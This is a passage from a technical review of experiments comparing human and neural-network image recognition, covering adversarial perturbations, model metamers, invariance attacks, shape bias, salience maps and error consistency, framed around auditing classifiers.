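The 90% figure does not show whether the altered pictures looked like something else or like nothing in particular, because someone choosing among nine categories at random would depart from the original label 89% of the time. A second test could distinguish these possibilities because the researchers aimed each picture at a chosen category. People chose that category 60% of the time, against a chance level of about 11%. Moving the photograph towards a real picture from the target category, within the same budget, did not raise the rate. People also chose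 the target category for altered photographs from the internet and social media (55% of the time) and for altered images of pure noise (70%).

Gaziv and colleagues describe these perturbations as low-norm, which can mislead a reader who takes it to mean invisible. They used images of 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1, so a budget of 30 spread evenly changes each value by

$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} = 0.077,$$

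or about 20 levels on the 0 to 255 scale. On mid-grey, a checkerboard that goes up and down by 20 levels has a contrast of 33%, far above the roughly 1% that people can detect. If the search concentrated the budget on a tenth of the values, it could move each of them by 62 levels. The usual ImageNet budget of 4 levels allows only a fifth of this norm.

They call a norm of 30 low because two ImageNet pictures typically lie about 130 apart, so a change of that size takes an image less than a quarter of the way to another. They also estimated that random noise with a norm of up to 30 leaves people's answers stable. A change of this size is thus visible but usually doesn't alter what people answer, unless its direction was computed with a suitable network.

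Perturbations from the ordinary network failed to sway people, but this is consistent with the 52% from the side-by-side experiments. Gaziv and colleagues had people name a single picture, a task on which Veerabadran and colleagues also found little effect. The earlier perturbations came from several networks combined and had to survive random rotation, scaling and shifting of the picture, which may have made them sway people more than those from a single ResNet-50.

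Adversarial training made the network's sensitivity to perturbations more like people's. People were still less sensitive, typically needing perturbations about twice as large to be disrupted as much as a second network trained the same way. Gaziv and colleagues caution that their results come mainly from one type of network and one norm for measuring perturbation size, and that they do not know whether every photograph can be perturbed slightly to have this effect.

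It is also unclear whether these people made a mistake. If six in ten people who have never seen the original call the altered picture a bird, it may now be a picture of a bird. Bartoldson and colleagues faced the same problem with altered CIFAR-10 images that people and the classifier mislabeled in the same way. Elsayed and colleagues assumed that their changes were too small to alter the true category, but an auditor cannot assume this for changes with a norm of 30.

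### Whether resistant classifiers see what people see

The success of these perturbations might suggest that adversarially trained networks rely on the same features as people. Reznik and colleagues tested this in 2026 with four such networks and the computer-generated images described earlier, each of which gets different labels from two of the networks. Each of the 60 participants judged the 168 images made for one pair of networks, without knowing that the two labels offered came from two models.

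Agreement between people and each of the four networks was near chance. This was partly inevitable, because every choice that matched one network in a pair went against the other, so the average over the pair had to be 50%. But no network stood out from the rest. The researchers checked that the test could detect such a difference by simulating participants whose choices followed one of the networks, and that network scored between 85% and 88%. Real participants also agreed with one another more than with the networks, so they were responding to something in the images that the networks did not capture, rather than guessing.

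In 2020, Dujmović and colleagues tested people on images that fooled nearly all of their ten networks, and also found that people agreed with one another more than with the networks.

The 2023 and 2026 results are compatible. Gaziv and colleagues used a network to push a photograph hard towards one of nine broad categories, which requires the network to share only some features with people. Reznik and colleagues looked for images on which two networks disagree, where any peculiarities of the networks have the most influence. A network can therefore be a good tool for changing what people see and still predict their answers poorly elsewhere. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2026) describes the wider evidence as similarly divided, with some studies finding that adversarial training brings networks closer to people and others finding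 that resistant networks may not use human-like features unless researchers train them to.

### What the brain does with an altered photograph

People's choices show only the end result of their visual processing. *Dissociable Neural Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Images in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2021) examined earlier stages using brain scans of three people viewing 120 images. Forty were ordinary photographs. Another 40 were the same photographs with faint noise that made AlexNet mislabel them. The last 40 looked like meaningless noise to people, but AlexNet gave each, with more than 99% confidence, the label of one of the photographs.

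For each kind of image, the researchers measured how much the pattern of activity in a brain area differed between every two of the 40 images, to make a 40-by-40 table. They then correlated the tables. A high correlation between the tables for the photographs and the altered photographs means that pairs of photographs that produce similar activity in the brain area tend to do so after they are altered too. The researchers did the same with the activations in each layer of AlexNet.

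In all five visual areas and all three people, the altered photographs resembled the originals more than the noise images did, as one would expect from what people see. The same was true in AlexNet's first six layers. The seventh layer showed no reliable difference, and only in the output layer were the noise images closer to the originals. The network's strange answers thus seem to emerge very late, after most of its processing has treated the altered photograph much like the original.

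That fits the linear argument from the theory section, in which many small shifts add up to a large change in one score. Such shifts could leave the overall arrangement of images almost intact. For the same reason, the correlations are too coarse to show whether the noise moved the participants' brain responses slightly towards the wrong label. The study also tested only three people, one of them a member of the research team, and used a network that was already old. Veerabadran and colleagues cite another scanning study, by Han and colleagues (2019), which found that early visual areas respond differently to adversarial perturbations than to random noise. That difference is necessary if the perturbations are to sway people in a particular direction.

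### Shared sensitivity, guessing or a weak response

The forced-choice results could mean that people and networks are sensitive to the same patterns. They could also mean that people make educated guesses from visible features and the labels they are offered, or that people respond as networks do, but so weakly that it matters little.

Guessing best explains the results for the fooling images. It explains why agreement fell sharply when Dujmović and colleagues offered similar labels as alternatives, and why it varied so much between images made in the same way. It explains the cat-or-truck pairs less well, because a change of 2 levels is hard to see and people's answers about the same two pictures changed with the question. Even people who guess must base their answers on something, and the perturbations are the only difference between those pictures.

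The most plausible reading is that people respond to faint perturbations from ordinary networks, but only weakly, which fits both the 52% and the few errors in naming. People and networks then share a sensitivity in a limited sense, because the perturbations sway them in the same direction but not with the same strength. Testing similar categories in the side-by-side design would help to settle how specific that shared direction is. If people also leaned towards "wolf" over "dog" when a network did, a coarse hint of fur or straight edges could not explain it.

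Perturbations from adversarially trained networks, by contrast, strongly shift people's judgements towards a chosen category, which neither guessing nor a weak response explains. But people can see these changes, and the picture's original label may no longer be correct.

### Choosing the question for a reviewer

If the perturbation came from an ordinary classifier, people will usually name the object in an altered photograph correctly, so an auditor can use their labels as the standard. If it came from an adversarially trained classifier, the auditor should have people label the altered photographs again.

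The lean doesn't help anyone spot an altered picture. Each participant in the side-by-side experiments made 96 choices, or 24 at each budget if the budgets were evenly spread. That gives one person's score a standard error of about 10 points, too large to distinguish a true rate of 52% from guessing. The effect appears only across the roughly 9,300 choices the whole group made at each budget, and only in a side-by-side comparison, which reviewers can seldom make.

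Auditors may also want people to predict which wrong label a classifier will give, for example to find dangerous confusions. How well people do depends on the number and choice of alternatives. If a test pairs the classifier's label with a random one, reviewers will score around 74% and look like good predictors. A test with close alternatives will show whether they can tell "volcano" from "table lamp". Practice may help, since Zhou and Firestone found that accuracy on the static-like images rose over the eight trials. However, participants saw the same eight images each time and could have improved by elimination.

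Veerabadran and colleagues raise a different worry, that someone might use a network to shift the judgement of a large audience by a small amount. Elsayed and colleagues had already imagined altering a politician's photograph to make them look unusually trustworthy or untrustworthy. The 2023 experiments used only physical categories such as cats and bottles, and Veerabadran and colleagues leave open whether a perturbation can shift an impression like trust.

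## Experiments with images that a model treats as equivalent and people do not

The perturbations described so far greatly change a classifier's output but barely affect what people see. A classifier can also fail in the opposite way, by giving the same answer after a change that turns the picture into something else. The simplest case is a classifier that answers "vase" to every image. No perturbation can change its label, so it passes any robustness test, even though it is wrong about every image of anything else. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, use a constant classifier like this to argue that an evaluation should measure invariance as well as accuracy and sensitivity.

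Their next, less trivial example uses MNIST, a set of handwritten digits 28 pixels a side, in which most pixels are close to pure black or pure white. If a classifier first rounds every value to 0 or 1, it loses little accuracy, and most changes smaller than half the range disappear. But someone can draw the extra strokes of a 4 onto a 1, just faint enough for the rounding to erase them. A person reads a 4, while the rest of the classifier receives exactly the same 1 as before.

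### How to make a model metamer

Few invariances are as easy to spot as a rounding step. A network discards information gradually, over many layers. If a layer averages two neighbouring pixels, the pairs (100, 50) and (60, 90) both become 75, and no later layer can tell them apart. A model metamer exploits all such losses up to a chosen stage. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, make one as follows:

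1. Run a photograph through the model and record the activations *A* at the chosen stage.
2. Create an image of random noise around mid-grey, run it through the same model and record its activations *A*′ at the same stage.
3. Compute the mismatch, ‖*A* − *A*′‖ / ‖*A*‖.
4. Find the gradient of the mismatch with respect to the pixels, and change the pixels slightly to reduce it. The weights stay fixed.
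5. Repeat for 24,000 steps.
6. Check the match, and discard the image if it fails.

This is the same gradient method used to find adversarial perturbations, but with no limit on how much the image can change. The team starts from noise so that the result is not biased towards any particular object.

The activations never match exactly, so Feather and colleagues compared each metamer with its photograph on three measures of similarity. They kept the metamer only if all three values fell outside the range found among a million random pairs of training images and the model gave it the same label as the photograph. In a network where each stage feeds only the next, a good match at one stage carries through to all later ones. Earlier stages may still differ, which is why the metamer need not look like the photograph.

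### What people recognise

The team made metamers from 400 photographs, 25 for each of 16 everyday categories such as dog, boat and clock. Online participants saw an image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and then clicked one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw each photograph at most once, either unaltered or as a metamer from one stage of one model.

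For all ten standard visual models, people recognised fewer metamers when these were matched to the photographs at later stages of the model, and were close to guessing at the latest stages. Many of these images look like noise, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern. The models recognised the same images as well as they recognised the photographs. Five of the models had been pretrained on larger datasets than ImageNet, but this did not make their metamers easier for people to recognise. A high score at predicting brain responses to images did not help either, since two of the models ranked first and second on a benchmark for this when the experiment ran.

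Feather and colleagues acknowledge that a 16-way choice makes the models look better than they are. Five of the 16 categories are animals, so a participant who could tell only that a picture showed an animal would choose the right one 20% of the time. Scores near chance therefore mean that people got almost no information from the late-stage images.

### Why the test asks for recognition

The word "metamer" comes from colour research, where it means two lights that differ physically but look identical. Feather and colleagues chose not to use the traditional test, which would ask people whether they can tell the photograph from its metamer. People can tell two pictures of a vase apart by the background, the lighting or a scratch on the glaze, but a classifier trained only to name objects doesn't need to preserve those details. Almost any classifier would therefore fail the test, including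 one that ignored only what is irrelevant to naming objects.

Asking people to recognise a metamer is fairer than asking them to tell it apart from the original photograph, because recognition is the task that the model does. If the model has learned human-like invariances for naming objects, any image it treats as equivalent to a photograph of a vase should still look like a vase to people. A model that fails this test would also fail the stricter one, because people who cannot recognise a metamer could also tell it apart from the photograph.

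Passing the recognition test proves little, however. A "model" that simply copied its input would pass, because its only metamers are the photographs themselves.

### One model's peculiarities

Feather and colleagues also showed each model's metamers to the other models. Late-stage metamers from an ordinary ResNet-50 were mostly unrecognisable to them. Across 219 stages of the visual models, average recognition by other models correlated strongly with recognition by people. So most of the invariances that made metamers unrecognisable were each specific to a single network. If the task had required them, the other models would have shared them.

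People might have peculiar invariances of their own, in which case the mismatch would be a general feature of recognition systems. Nobody can check this directly, because making a human metamer would require access to the activity of a whole visual system. Feather and colleagues reply that recognition systems need not have such invariances, since changes to the models' training and design reduced them substantially.

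Adversarial training made metamers more recognisable in every network tested, while training on random noise of the same size did not. But late-stage metamers were still less recognisable than the photographs. Among 25 adversarially trained models, resistance to attack correlated only weakly with how recognisable the metamers were, and the correlation was not statistically significant (0.31, *p* = 0.099).

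Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted adversarial attacks about equally well, but the metamers of one were much easier for people to recognise. That version blurs its internal maps before shrinking them, which removes false patterns that shrinking would otherwise create. An auditor therefore cannot infer how recognisable a model's metamers will be from its place on a robustness leaderboard. Training on images with altered textures, which is meant to make a network rely more on shape, did not make metamers more recognisable.

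### Small edits that change the answer for people

A metamer can be very different from the original photograph, so it may not resemble any realistic input. Jacobsen and colleagues looked for the same failure in images close to the original. In an invariance attack, researchers make a small edit that changes what people see, then check whether the classifier's label also changes.

Their method alters images without using the classifier. For a given MNIST digit, it slightly rotates, shifts, stretches and slants the training images of all other digits, then finds the one that differs from the original in the fewest pixels. It copies over only the groups of pixels that matter. This changed an average of 25.9 of the 784 pixels, a count known as the L0 norm. A second version moves every pixel value towards the other digit by at most 0.3 of the range, which is an L-infinity limit.

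Forty people labelled the edited digits, mixed in with untouched ones. The few-pixel edits changed people's answer in 55 of 100 cases, and the L-infinity edits in 21. These seem to be counts based on the most popular answer, since Jacobsen and colleagues report 48 and 14 under a stricter rule that 70% of viewers must agree on the same new label.

They then gave the successful edits to classifiers. An ordinary classifier agreed with the new human label on 54% of the few-pixel edits, while one designed to resist such edits agreed on only 38%. The difference is about 9 images out of 55, and two other resistant classifiers scored 56% and 58%. On the L-infinity edits, the ordinary classifier and nearly all the resistant ones got every image wrong. The 2019 result is therefore suggestive at best.

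*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020), by the same five people, strengthened it. The table shows how often models agreed with the new human labels, counting only the edits that changed people's answer.

| Classifier | Few-pixel edits | L-infinity 0.3 | L-infinity 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ResNet-18) | 80% | 33% | 51% |
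| Designed to resist few-pixel changes | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Analysis by synthesis | 58% | 14% | 18% |
| Analysis by synthesis, rounded input | 47% | 0% | 8% |
| Adversarially trained, L-infinity 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarially trained, L2 budget of 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

The ordinary classifier now does best in every column. Its few-pixel score rose from 54% to 80%, while the resistant classifiers' scores in that column are the same in both papers. The size of the gap therefore depends on the choice of ordinary classifier. Some of the low scores also come from edits larger than the classifier was built to withstand. For example, a change of 25 pixels from blank to ink has an L2 norm of 5, which exceeds the limit of 2 in the last row.

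Tramèr and colleagues also trained a series of networks with increasing L-infinity budgets. The larger the budget, the less often the network agreed with people on the edited digits. Even networks trained with a budget below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did.

### Why no single budget fits

Robustness training tells a classifier to keep its label for every change within the budget. That is right only if no change within the budget alters what the picture shows. Tramèr and colleagues write the smallest change that gives an image *x* a different correct label as

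$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min \{ \|\Delta\| : \mathcal{O}(x + \Delta) \notin \{y, \bot\} \}$$

Here *y* is the original label, 𝒪 is the label that people would give, and ⊥ marks images that people cannot label. The distance to an image that people would label differently varies from picture to picture. In one ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch, replacing the small bird with a pineapple has an L2 norm of 19. In a hypothetical second photograph, a lorry fills the frame, and turning it into anything else takes a change with a norm of at least 60.

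A single budget of 30 is too large for the goldfinch, because a classifier that keeps its label for every change within 30 must call the pineapple a goldfinch. The same budget is too small for the lorry. Brightening the whole picture by 30 levels is a change with a norm of about 46 at 224 by 224 pixels, so a classifier could respond by changing its label to "train" and still pass the test, even though the picture still shows a lorry.

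A separate budget for each photograph would not solve the problem. With a budget just under 19 for the goldfinch, the classifier may still change its label when someone brightens the picture by 30 levels, although it plainly shows the same bird. Under the norm, the pineapple is closer to the original than the brighter goldfinch is, but people would judge the brighter goldfinch to be closer. As long as the norm ranks images differently from people, a budget below *ε*\* can leave the classifier too sensitive to some changes, and a budget above it makes the classifier too invariant to others.

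A better measure of distance would remove the conflict, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as classification. Suppose a distance always put images with the same human label closer together than images with different labels. One labelled example of each class would then be enough to classify every image, because each could take the label of its nearest example. Perceptual distances such as LPIPS can reduce the conflict, but removing it entirely would require solving classification.

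Training on MNIST can produce such over-invariant classifiers without any loss of test accuracy, because the test set does not contain the edited digits. Tramèr and colleagues point to features that are too robust. For example, the number of pixels brighter than half the range predicts fairly well whether an MNIST digit is an 8, even after changes of 0.4 per pixel, but it has very little to do with whether a person would read an 8.

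### A guarantee that people overturned

One classifier was mathematically proven to keep at least 87% of its test answers correct under any L-infinity change of up to 0.4. Tramèr and colleagues tested it on 100 digits edited within that limit. It gave the original label for 96% of them, consistent with the proof, but matched the labels people gave the edited digits for only 63%.

One member of the team then altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the same budget. These edits changed people's answers 88% of the time, compared with 37% for the automatic method. The classifier agreed with people on 12% of the edited digits, about the rate expected from guessing. The proof is sound, but it defines the correct answer as the original picture's label, which hand edits within the budget can make wrong.

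Tramèr and colleagues used digits because in 2020 no classifier of natural photographs resisted changes large enough to show the problem clearly. Stronger classifiers now exist, such as the CIFAR-10 classifier that Bartoldson and colleagues tested in 2024. If people no longer see the original class in some of the altered pictures it appeared to classify correctly, those are failures of this kind.

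### Images that make models disagree

Another way to find such failures is to compare several models. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, synthesised images that different classifiers labelled differently, using handwritten digits and small photographs of objects. People then judged which categories each image showed. When two classifiers disagree about an image, at most one can match a given human answer, so every image helps to rank the models without anyone having to decide the correct label in advance.

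The models that best predicted people's answers learn what images look like as well as how to label them, but none fully explained those answers. The 2026 study by Reznik and colleagues is based on the same reasoning.

This design cannot find an invariance that all the models share. If two classifiers are both insensitive to a faint stroke, they will agree on the altered digit, and a search for disagreement will miss it. A search for metamers does not have this limitation, because it needs only one model.

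### Newer searches, from the model's side and from the viewer's

Making a metamer requires access to a model's activations and gradients. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (Tausani, Muratore and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, that needs only the model's responses. An evolutionary search adjusts the 4,096 numbers that control an image generator. It tries to keep one output of the classifier (say, the score for "cup") close to its value for a reference image, while making the image as different as possible from the reference at some earlier stage, which can be the pixels themselves.

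In a first test on an adversarially trained ResNet-50, the images were about 271 from their references in L2 norm, roughly twice the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet pictures. The chosen score fell by 34% on average, so the classifier treats the images as similar to their references rather than identical. The method controls only the chosen score, so an auditor would have to check that no other label had overtaken it.

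Twenty-five people then saw such images for 50 milliseconds each and chose among 12 categories. They recognised images from the adversarially trained network more easily than images from an ordinary one. This advantage shrank when the search pushed the images apart at deeper stages, because the adversarially trained network's images became harder to recognise and the ordinary network's became easier. Tausani and colleagues conclude that adversarial training with an L2 budget did not make the network's high-level invariances more like those of people.

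That is compatible with the metamer results, where late stages of ordinary networks did worst, because the two methods treat the chosen stage differently. A metamer matches its reference image's activations at that stage, while Stretch-and-Squeeze pushes the image's activations there away from the reference's and holds the output steady. The Stretch-and-Squeeze generator was also trained on natural pictures, which keeps the results from collapsing into noise. Feather and colleagues deliberately avoided this kind of constraint because it can hide how far a model's invariances differ from human ones.

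In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) alter a photograph step by step in directions taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, and use people's answers to find where the change becomes noticeable. In each trial, a participant sees the original and the altered picture in random order, then one of them again, and says which it was. Two correct answers in a row make the next change smaller, and one mistake makes it larger. The procedure settles at the size of change where participants have a 50% chance of giving two correct answers in a row, so the chance *p* of one correct answer satisfies *p*² = 0.5, or *p* ≈ 70.7%.

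The eight participants needed larger changes to notice alterations based on the network's first layer than those based on later layers. The network responds to even tiny first-layer alterations, so Kamao and colleagues take this as a sign that its early processing matches human vision less well than its late processing.

This is the more familiar mismatch, in which a model is sensitive where people are not, and it is consistent with the finding that early-stage metamers are easy to recognise. The pictures also appeared 4 to 12 degrees from the centre of gaze, where the eye blurs fine detail, so some of the weakness at the first layer may come from the eye rather than from later processing.

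### Adding the test to an audit

The usual robustness test, which uses perturbation attacks, misses excessive invariance and may even reward it. Jacobsen and colleagues show that perturbation and invariance attacks can each completely miss failures that the other finds. They built a classifier to distinguish points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, and made it ignore 10 of the dimensions. It classified almost every test point correctly. Perturbation attacks could fool it only on the outer sphere, and invariance attacks only on the inner one.

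To cover the gap, an auditor could make metamers from the classifier's final stage and ask people what they show. This takes few trials. In 50 trials, people guessing among 16 categories would get about 3 right, with a standard deviation of 1.7, whereas people who recognised half the metamers would get 25. An auditor who has only the classifier's scores can use Stretch-and-Squeeze instead, though a full run scores 25,000 images (500 rounds of 50), which an online service may not allow. Other models' recognition of the images tracks people's, so those models can screen the images first and leave people fewer to judge.

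The first check shows that the classifier labels some images as vases when they are not, but most such images will never turn up in use. The second check uses images closer to ordinary inputs. Reviewers edit real pictures by hand, within a set limit on the size of the change, until the correct label changes, and the auditor records whether the classifier's label changes too. Other people should label the edited pictures, as the 40 evaluators did for the digits, because the person who made an edit knows what it is meant to show.

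Reviewers say what each picture shows, which they can do without knowing how the classifier works. Numerical checks establish that the classifier responded in the same way to the picture of the vase and to the field of coloured blotches. Neither step needs a saliency map. A map might show that the classifier's answer depends on the pixels of the vase without revealing that the blotches produce the same answer.

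## Comparisons of the cues, image regions and errors of people and models

An auditor can also compare people and a classifier on ordinary photographs, or on photographs altered in ways that do not depend on the classifier, such as by adding blur or noise or removing parts. Researchers have used such pictures to compare the cues that people and classifiers use to label an image (texture or outline, for example), the regions they rely on, and the mistakes they make. Agreement with people on any of these makes a classifier look more trustworthy, often more than the evidence justifies.

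### Texture and shape

In most photographs, an object's outline and its surface suggest the same label, so a correct answer does not reveal which of them the classifier used. Geirhos and colleagues separated the two in a 2019 paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They repainted photographs with the texture of a different object, giving a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. People and convolutional networks then chose among 16 categories. The measure, called shape bias, counts only the answers that match one of the two cues:

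$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{\text{shape answers}}{\text{shape answers} + \text{texture answers}}$$

People had a shape bias of about 96%, compared with about 22% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Training the network on photographs repainted in many styles, so that texture no longer predicted the label, raised its shape bias to about 81%.

The gap has since narrowed for large models. In 2023, Dehghani and colleagues reported a shape bias of 87% for a vision transformer with 22 billion weights. An auditor should measure a classifier's shape bias rather than assume it from the 2019 result.

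Shape bias can also overstate how well a model recognises shapes, because it ignores answers that match neither cue. Suppose a classifier names the shape on 20 of 100 repainted pictures, the texture on 5 and something else on 75. Its shape bias is 80%, but it recognised the shape in only 20% of the pictures. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, therefore used both shape bias and the share of all answers that match the shape.

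This design lets the experimenter change a cue and record what happens to the answer. But images such as cats with elephant skin do not occur in use, so the test measures which cue is followed when cues conflict, not how often that preference causes a mistake. The result matters most where textures will change after deployment, for instance if a classifier trained on glazed vases has to recognise painted ones.

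### How researchers collect importance maps from people

To compare regions, researchers need a map of what matters to people in a picture. They can make one in several ways:

| Method | What the participant does | What the map records |
|---|---|---|
| Eye tracking | Looks freely, searches for a named object, or searches for whatever stands out | Where the gaze lands |
| Rating | Sees small circular patches and rates how recognisable each one is | Which parts seem informative |
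| Clicking | Marks the parts that would help a partner name the object | Which parts people choose to show |
| Dot discrimination | Says whether a red dot on the picture has moved | Where people judge position precisely |
| Dot memory | Puts a dot back from memory, for the next participant to copy | Which landmarks attract remembered positions |
| Masking | Names the object when only part of it is visible | Whether that part is enough |

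These methods produce different maps. In *Passive Attention in Artificial Neural Networks Predicts Human Visual Selectivity*, Langlois, Zhao and colleagues (2021) ran the rating task and both dot tasks on 25 pictures that already had eye-tracking data. The three eye-tracking maps correlated strongly with one another (0.72 to 0.86) but only weakly with the dot-memory maps (0.14 to 0.17). Whether a model "looks where people look" therefore depends on which task people were given.

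Clicking is the cheapest method for large image collections. In a game called Clicktionary, one player marks the parts of a picture that seem important, and those parts appear on a blank canvas until a second player can name the object. A pixel's importance is the share of players who marked it. Clicktionary covers only 200 ImageNet pictures. A later version, ClickMe, covers 196,499 but replaces the second player with a neural network, VGG16. Its players may have learned to mark what helps the network, so its maps may not reflect human vision alone.

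### Comparing the maps

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the ClickMe maps with maps from 84 networks. For each network they used the simple gradient map described earlier. They then computed Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of importance. For *n* regions without ties, it is

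$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)},$$

where *d*ᵢ is the difference between the two ranks of region *i*. Suppose a person ranks the regions of the vase photograph as rim, body, table, wall, and a classifier ranks them as body, rim, wall, table. Every rank differs by one, so *ρ* is 1 − 24/60 = 0.6. The result would be the same if nearly all of the classifier's sensitivity lay in the body of the vase or if it were spread almost evenly, because only the order counts.

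People do not agree perfectly with one another either. When Fel and colleagues split the players into two random halves, the maps from the two halves correlated at 0.66, and the researchers divided every network's score by this figure. DenseNet121, the network whose maps were most like people's, scored 38% on this scale, a raw correlation of about 0.25.

Among networks more accurate than DenseNet121, agreement with people fell as accuracy rose. ConvNeXt, the most accurate at 85.8% on ImageNet, scored 22% for agreement, no better than BagNet-33, which uses only small image patches and was 63% accurate. Fel and colleagues found the same trade-off with the Clicktionary maps.

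The researchers suggest that the newer networks may have become better than people at ImageNet, or may be exploiting shortcuts in a dataset whose labels contain errors. They consider the second explanation at least as likely as the first. The networks also differ in size, design and training data, so the decline across them cannot show which explanation is right.

The need to use one kind of map for every network also matters. A control experiment shows that a score can mean little. The average of all the ClickMe maps is a blob near the centre, because photographers tend to put the object in the middle. Only 42 of the 84 networks matched people's maps better than this blob, which is the same for every picture.

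Fel and colleagues compared people and networks in a masking experiment that doesn't use the model's map. They showed 199 people pictures in which some or all of the most important pixels, according to Clicktionary, were visible against a scrambled background. The visible share ranged from 1% to 100%, and people had 550 milliseconds to say whether the picture contained an animal. The researchers compared how quickly accuracy rose with the visible share for people and for each network. The trade-off appeared again, and BagNet-33 was closest to people.

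This is stronger evidence than a correlation between maps, because the experimenters changed the picture and recorded the answers. But they revealed only parts that people had chosen, so a network that uses other parts would do badly even if those other parts were good evidence.

### What a match between maps cannot show

A model's agreement with human salience maps can depend more on how researchers make the model's map than on the model itself. Langlois and colleagues applied several methods of making maps to a range of networks, blurred each set of maps by the amount that suited it best, and compared the results with the human maps. The method explained 35.9% of the variation in agreement, the network's design 25.3% and its training data 1.5%.

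The maps that best matched people's came from AlexNet, one of the oldest and simplest networks, using guided backpropagation. When averaged over noisy copies of the picture, they correlated at 0.71 with a combination of all six human maps. Grad-CAM maps of AlexNet were much less human-like. Both sets of maps came from the same network, so at least one of these scores is a poor guide to how human-like the network is.

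Guided backpropagation works backwards through the network like an ordinary gradient calculation but sets negative values to zero at each layer, so the result is no longer the gradient of the network's output. Adebayo and colleagues (2018) found that these maps hardly change when random numbers replace the weights in a network's later layers. Such a map can look convincing because it traces the object's edges, not because it shows what the label depends on. Langlois and colleagues also note that two older programs, which predict where people will look without using a deep network, match the human maps about as well.

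The team then ran two causal tests. In the first, they masked pictures with a network's map and showed them to people for 200 milliseconds. People recognised a picture better through its own map than through another picture's map, and the advantage was larger with the more human-like maps. In the second, masking pictures with human maps helped the networks in the same way. These tests show that the marked regions hold information that people and networks can both use, but not that they use the same information within those regions.

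Two classifiers can have salience maps that cover only the vase, even though one responds to its outline and the other to a faint texture in the glaze that a 2-level perturbation can reverse. Both maps agree with a person's map, so an auditor can't tell the classifiers apart from the maps alone. To do that, the auditor has to change the outline and the texture separately and see which change affects each classifier's score.

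### Counting shared mistakes

Mistakes need no map. An auditor can give a person and a classifier the same pictures and check whether they go wrong on the same ones. Accuracy alone does not reveal this, as ten imaginary pictures show:

| Observer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
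| Classifier A | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |
| Classifier B | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 80% |

Classifier A shares one mistake with the person and classifier B shares none. Error consistency, written *κ*, compares how often two observers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}, \qquad c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1 - p_1)(1 - p_2).$$

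Here *c*_obs is the observed share of pictures on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two accuracies. When both accuracies are 80%, *c*_exp is 0.68. Classifier A and the person are both right or both wrong on 8 of the 10 pictures, so *κ* = 0.12/0.32 = 0.375. For classifier B and the person, the count is 6, so *κ* = −0.08/0.32 = −0.25, the lowest value possible at this accuracy.

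It is tempting to treat a high *κ* as good news. For a reviewer who checks the classifier's labels, it is the opposite. If both observers have accuracy *p*, the formula can be rearranged to give the share of pictures that both get wrong:

$$w = (1 - p)^2 + \kappa\, p(1 - p).$$

If a person and a classifier are each 80% accurate and their errors overlap only by chance (*κ* = 0), both are wrong on 4% of pictures. A person who reviews 100 pictures without seeing the classifier's answers would then catch 16 of its 20 mistakes. At *κ* = 0.4, both are wrong on 10.4% of pictures, so the person would catch only about 10 of the 20. People can more easily understand a classifier that makes mistakes like theirs, but they are less able to correct it.

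### When the best models beat the best people

Until a few years ago, people recognised damaged pictures far better than models did. The standard test, ImageNet-C, adds noise, blur and similar damage to photographs. Training sets collected from the web now include many examples of these, so a model trained on one can score well on ImageNet-C without being able to handle new kinds of damage. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) introduces six artificial distortions, each at five strengths, that are unlikely to occur even in web-scale collections.

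They tested 19 people in a laboratory, with 11,400 trials in total. Each participant saw a picture for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to choose one of 16 categories. The researchers compared the best person with the best of 58 vision models for each distortion. They also took one large vision transformer and trained it further on pictures with the same distortions, to check that the damaged pictures still contained enough information:

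| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Best person and best model | Transformer's accuracy before and after further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces small tiles with other pictures of similar colour | Similar | 45.2%, 80.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips of the picture and its colour channels | Similar | 69.8%, 96.8% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as bent line segments | Similar, with people ahead at the greatest strength | 51.2%, 93.6% |
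| Geometric shapes | Overlays circles, squares and stars | Model far ahead | 64.4%, 89.8% |
| Stickers | Covers parts with patches of other images | Model far ahead | 24.6%, 67.4% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Changes the brightness of tiles in a checkerboard pattern | Model far ahead | 88.2%, 97.8% |

The comparison shows that people do not always cope better than models with unfamiliar damage to images. It does not show that any single model beats people on every distortion, because the best model can differ from one distortion to the next. If reviewers label badly damaged pictures rather than the undamaged originals, an auditor who uses their labels as the standard may mark a model's correct labels as errors.

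Error consistency between people and models ranged from 0 to 0.4, about the same as in a 2021 study of older models and different pictures. Models have thus become much more accurate on difficult pictures, but their errors have not become more like people's. Li and colleagues suspect the models combine several cues, including the background, but did not test which cues the models used.

### How hard the picture is for people

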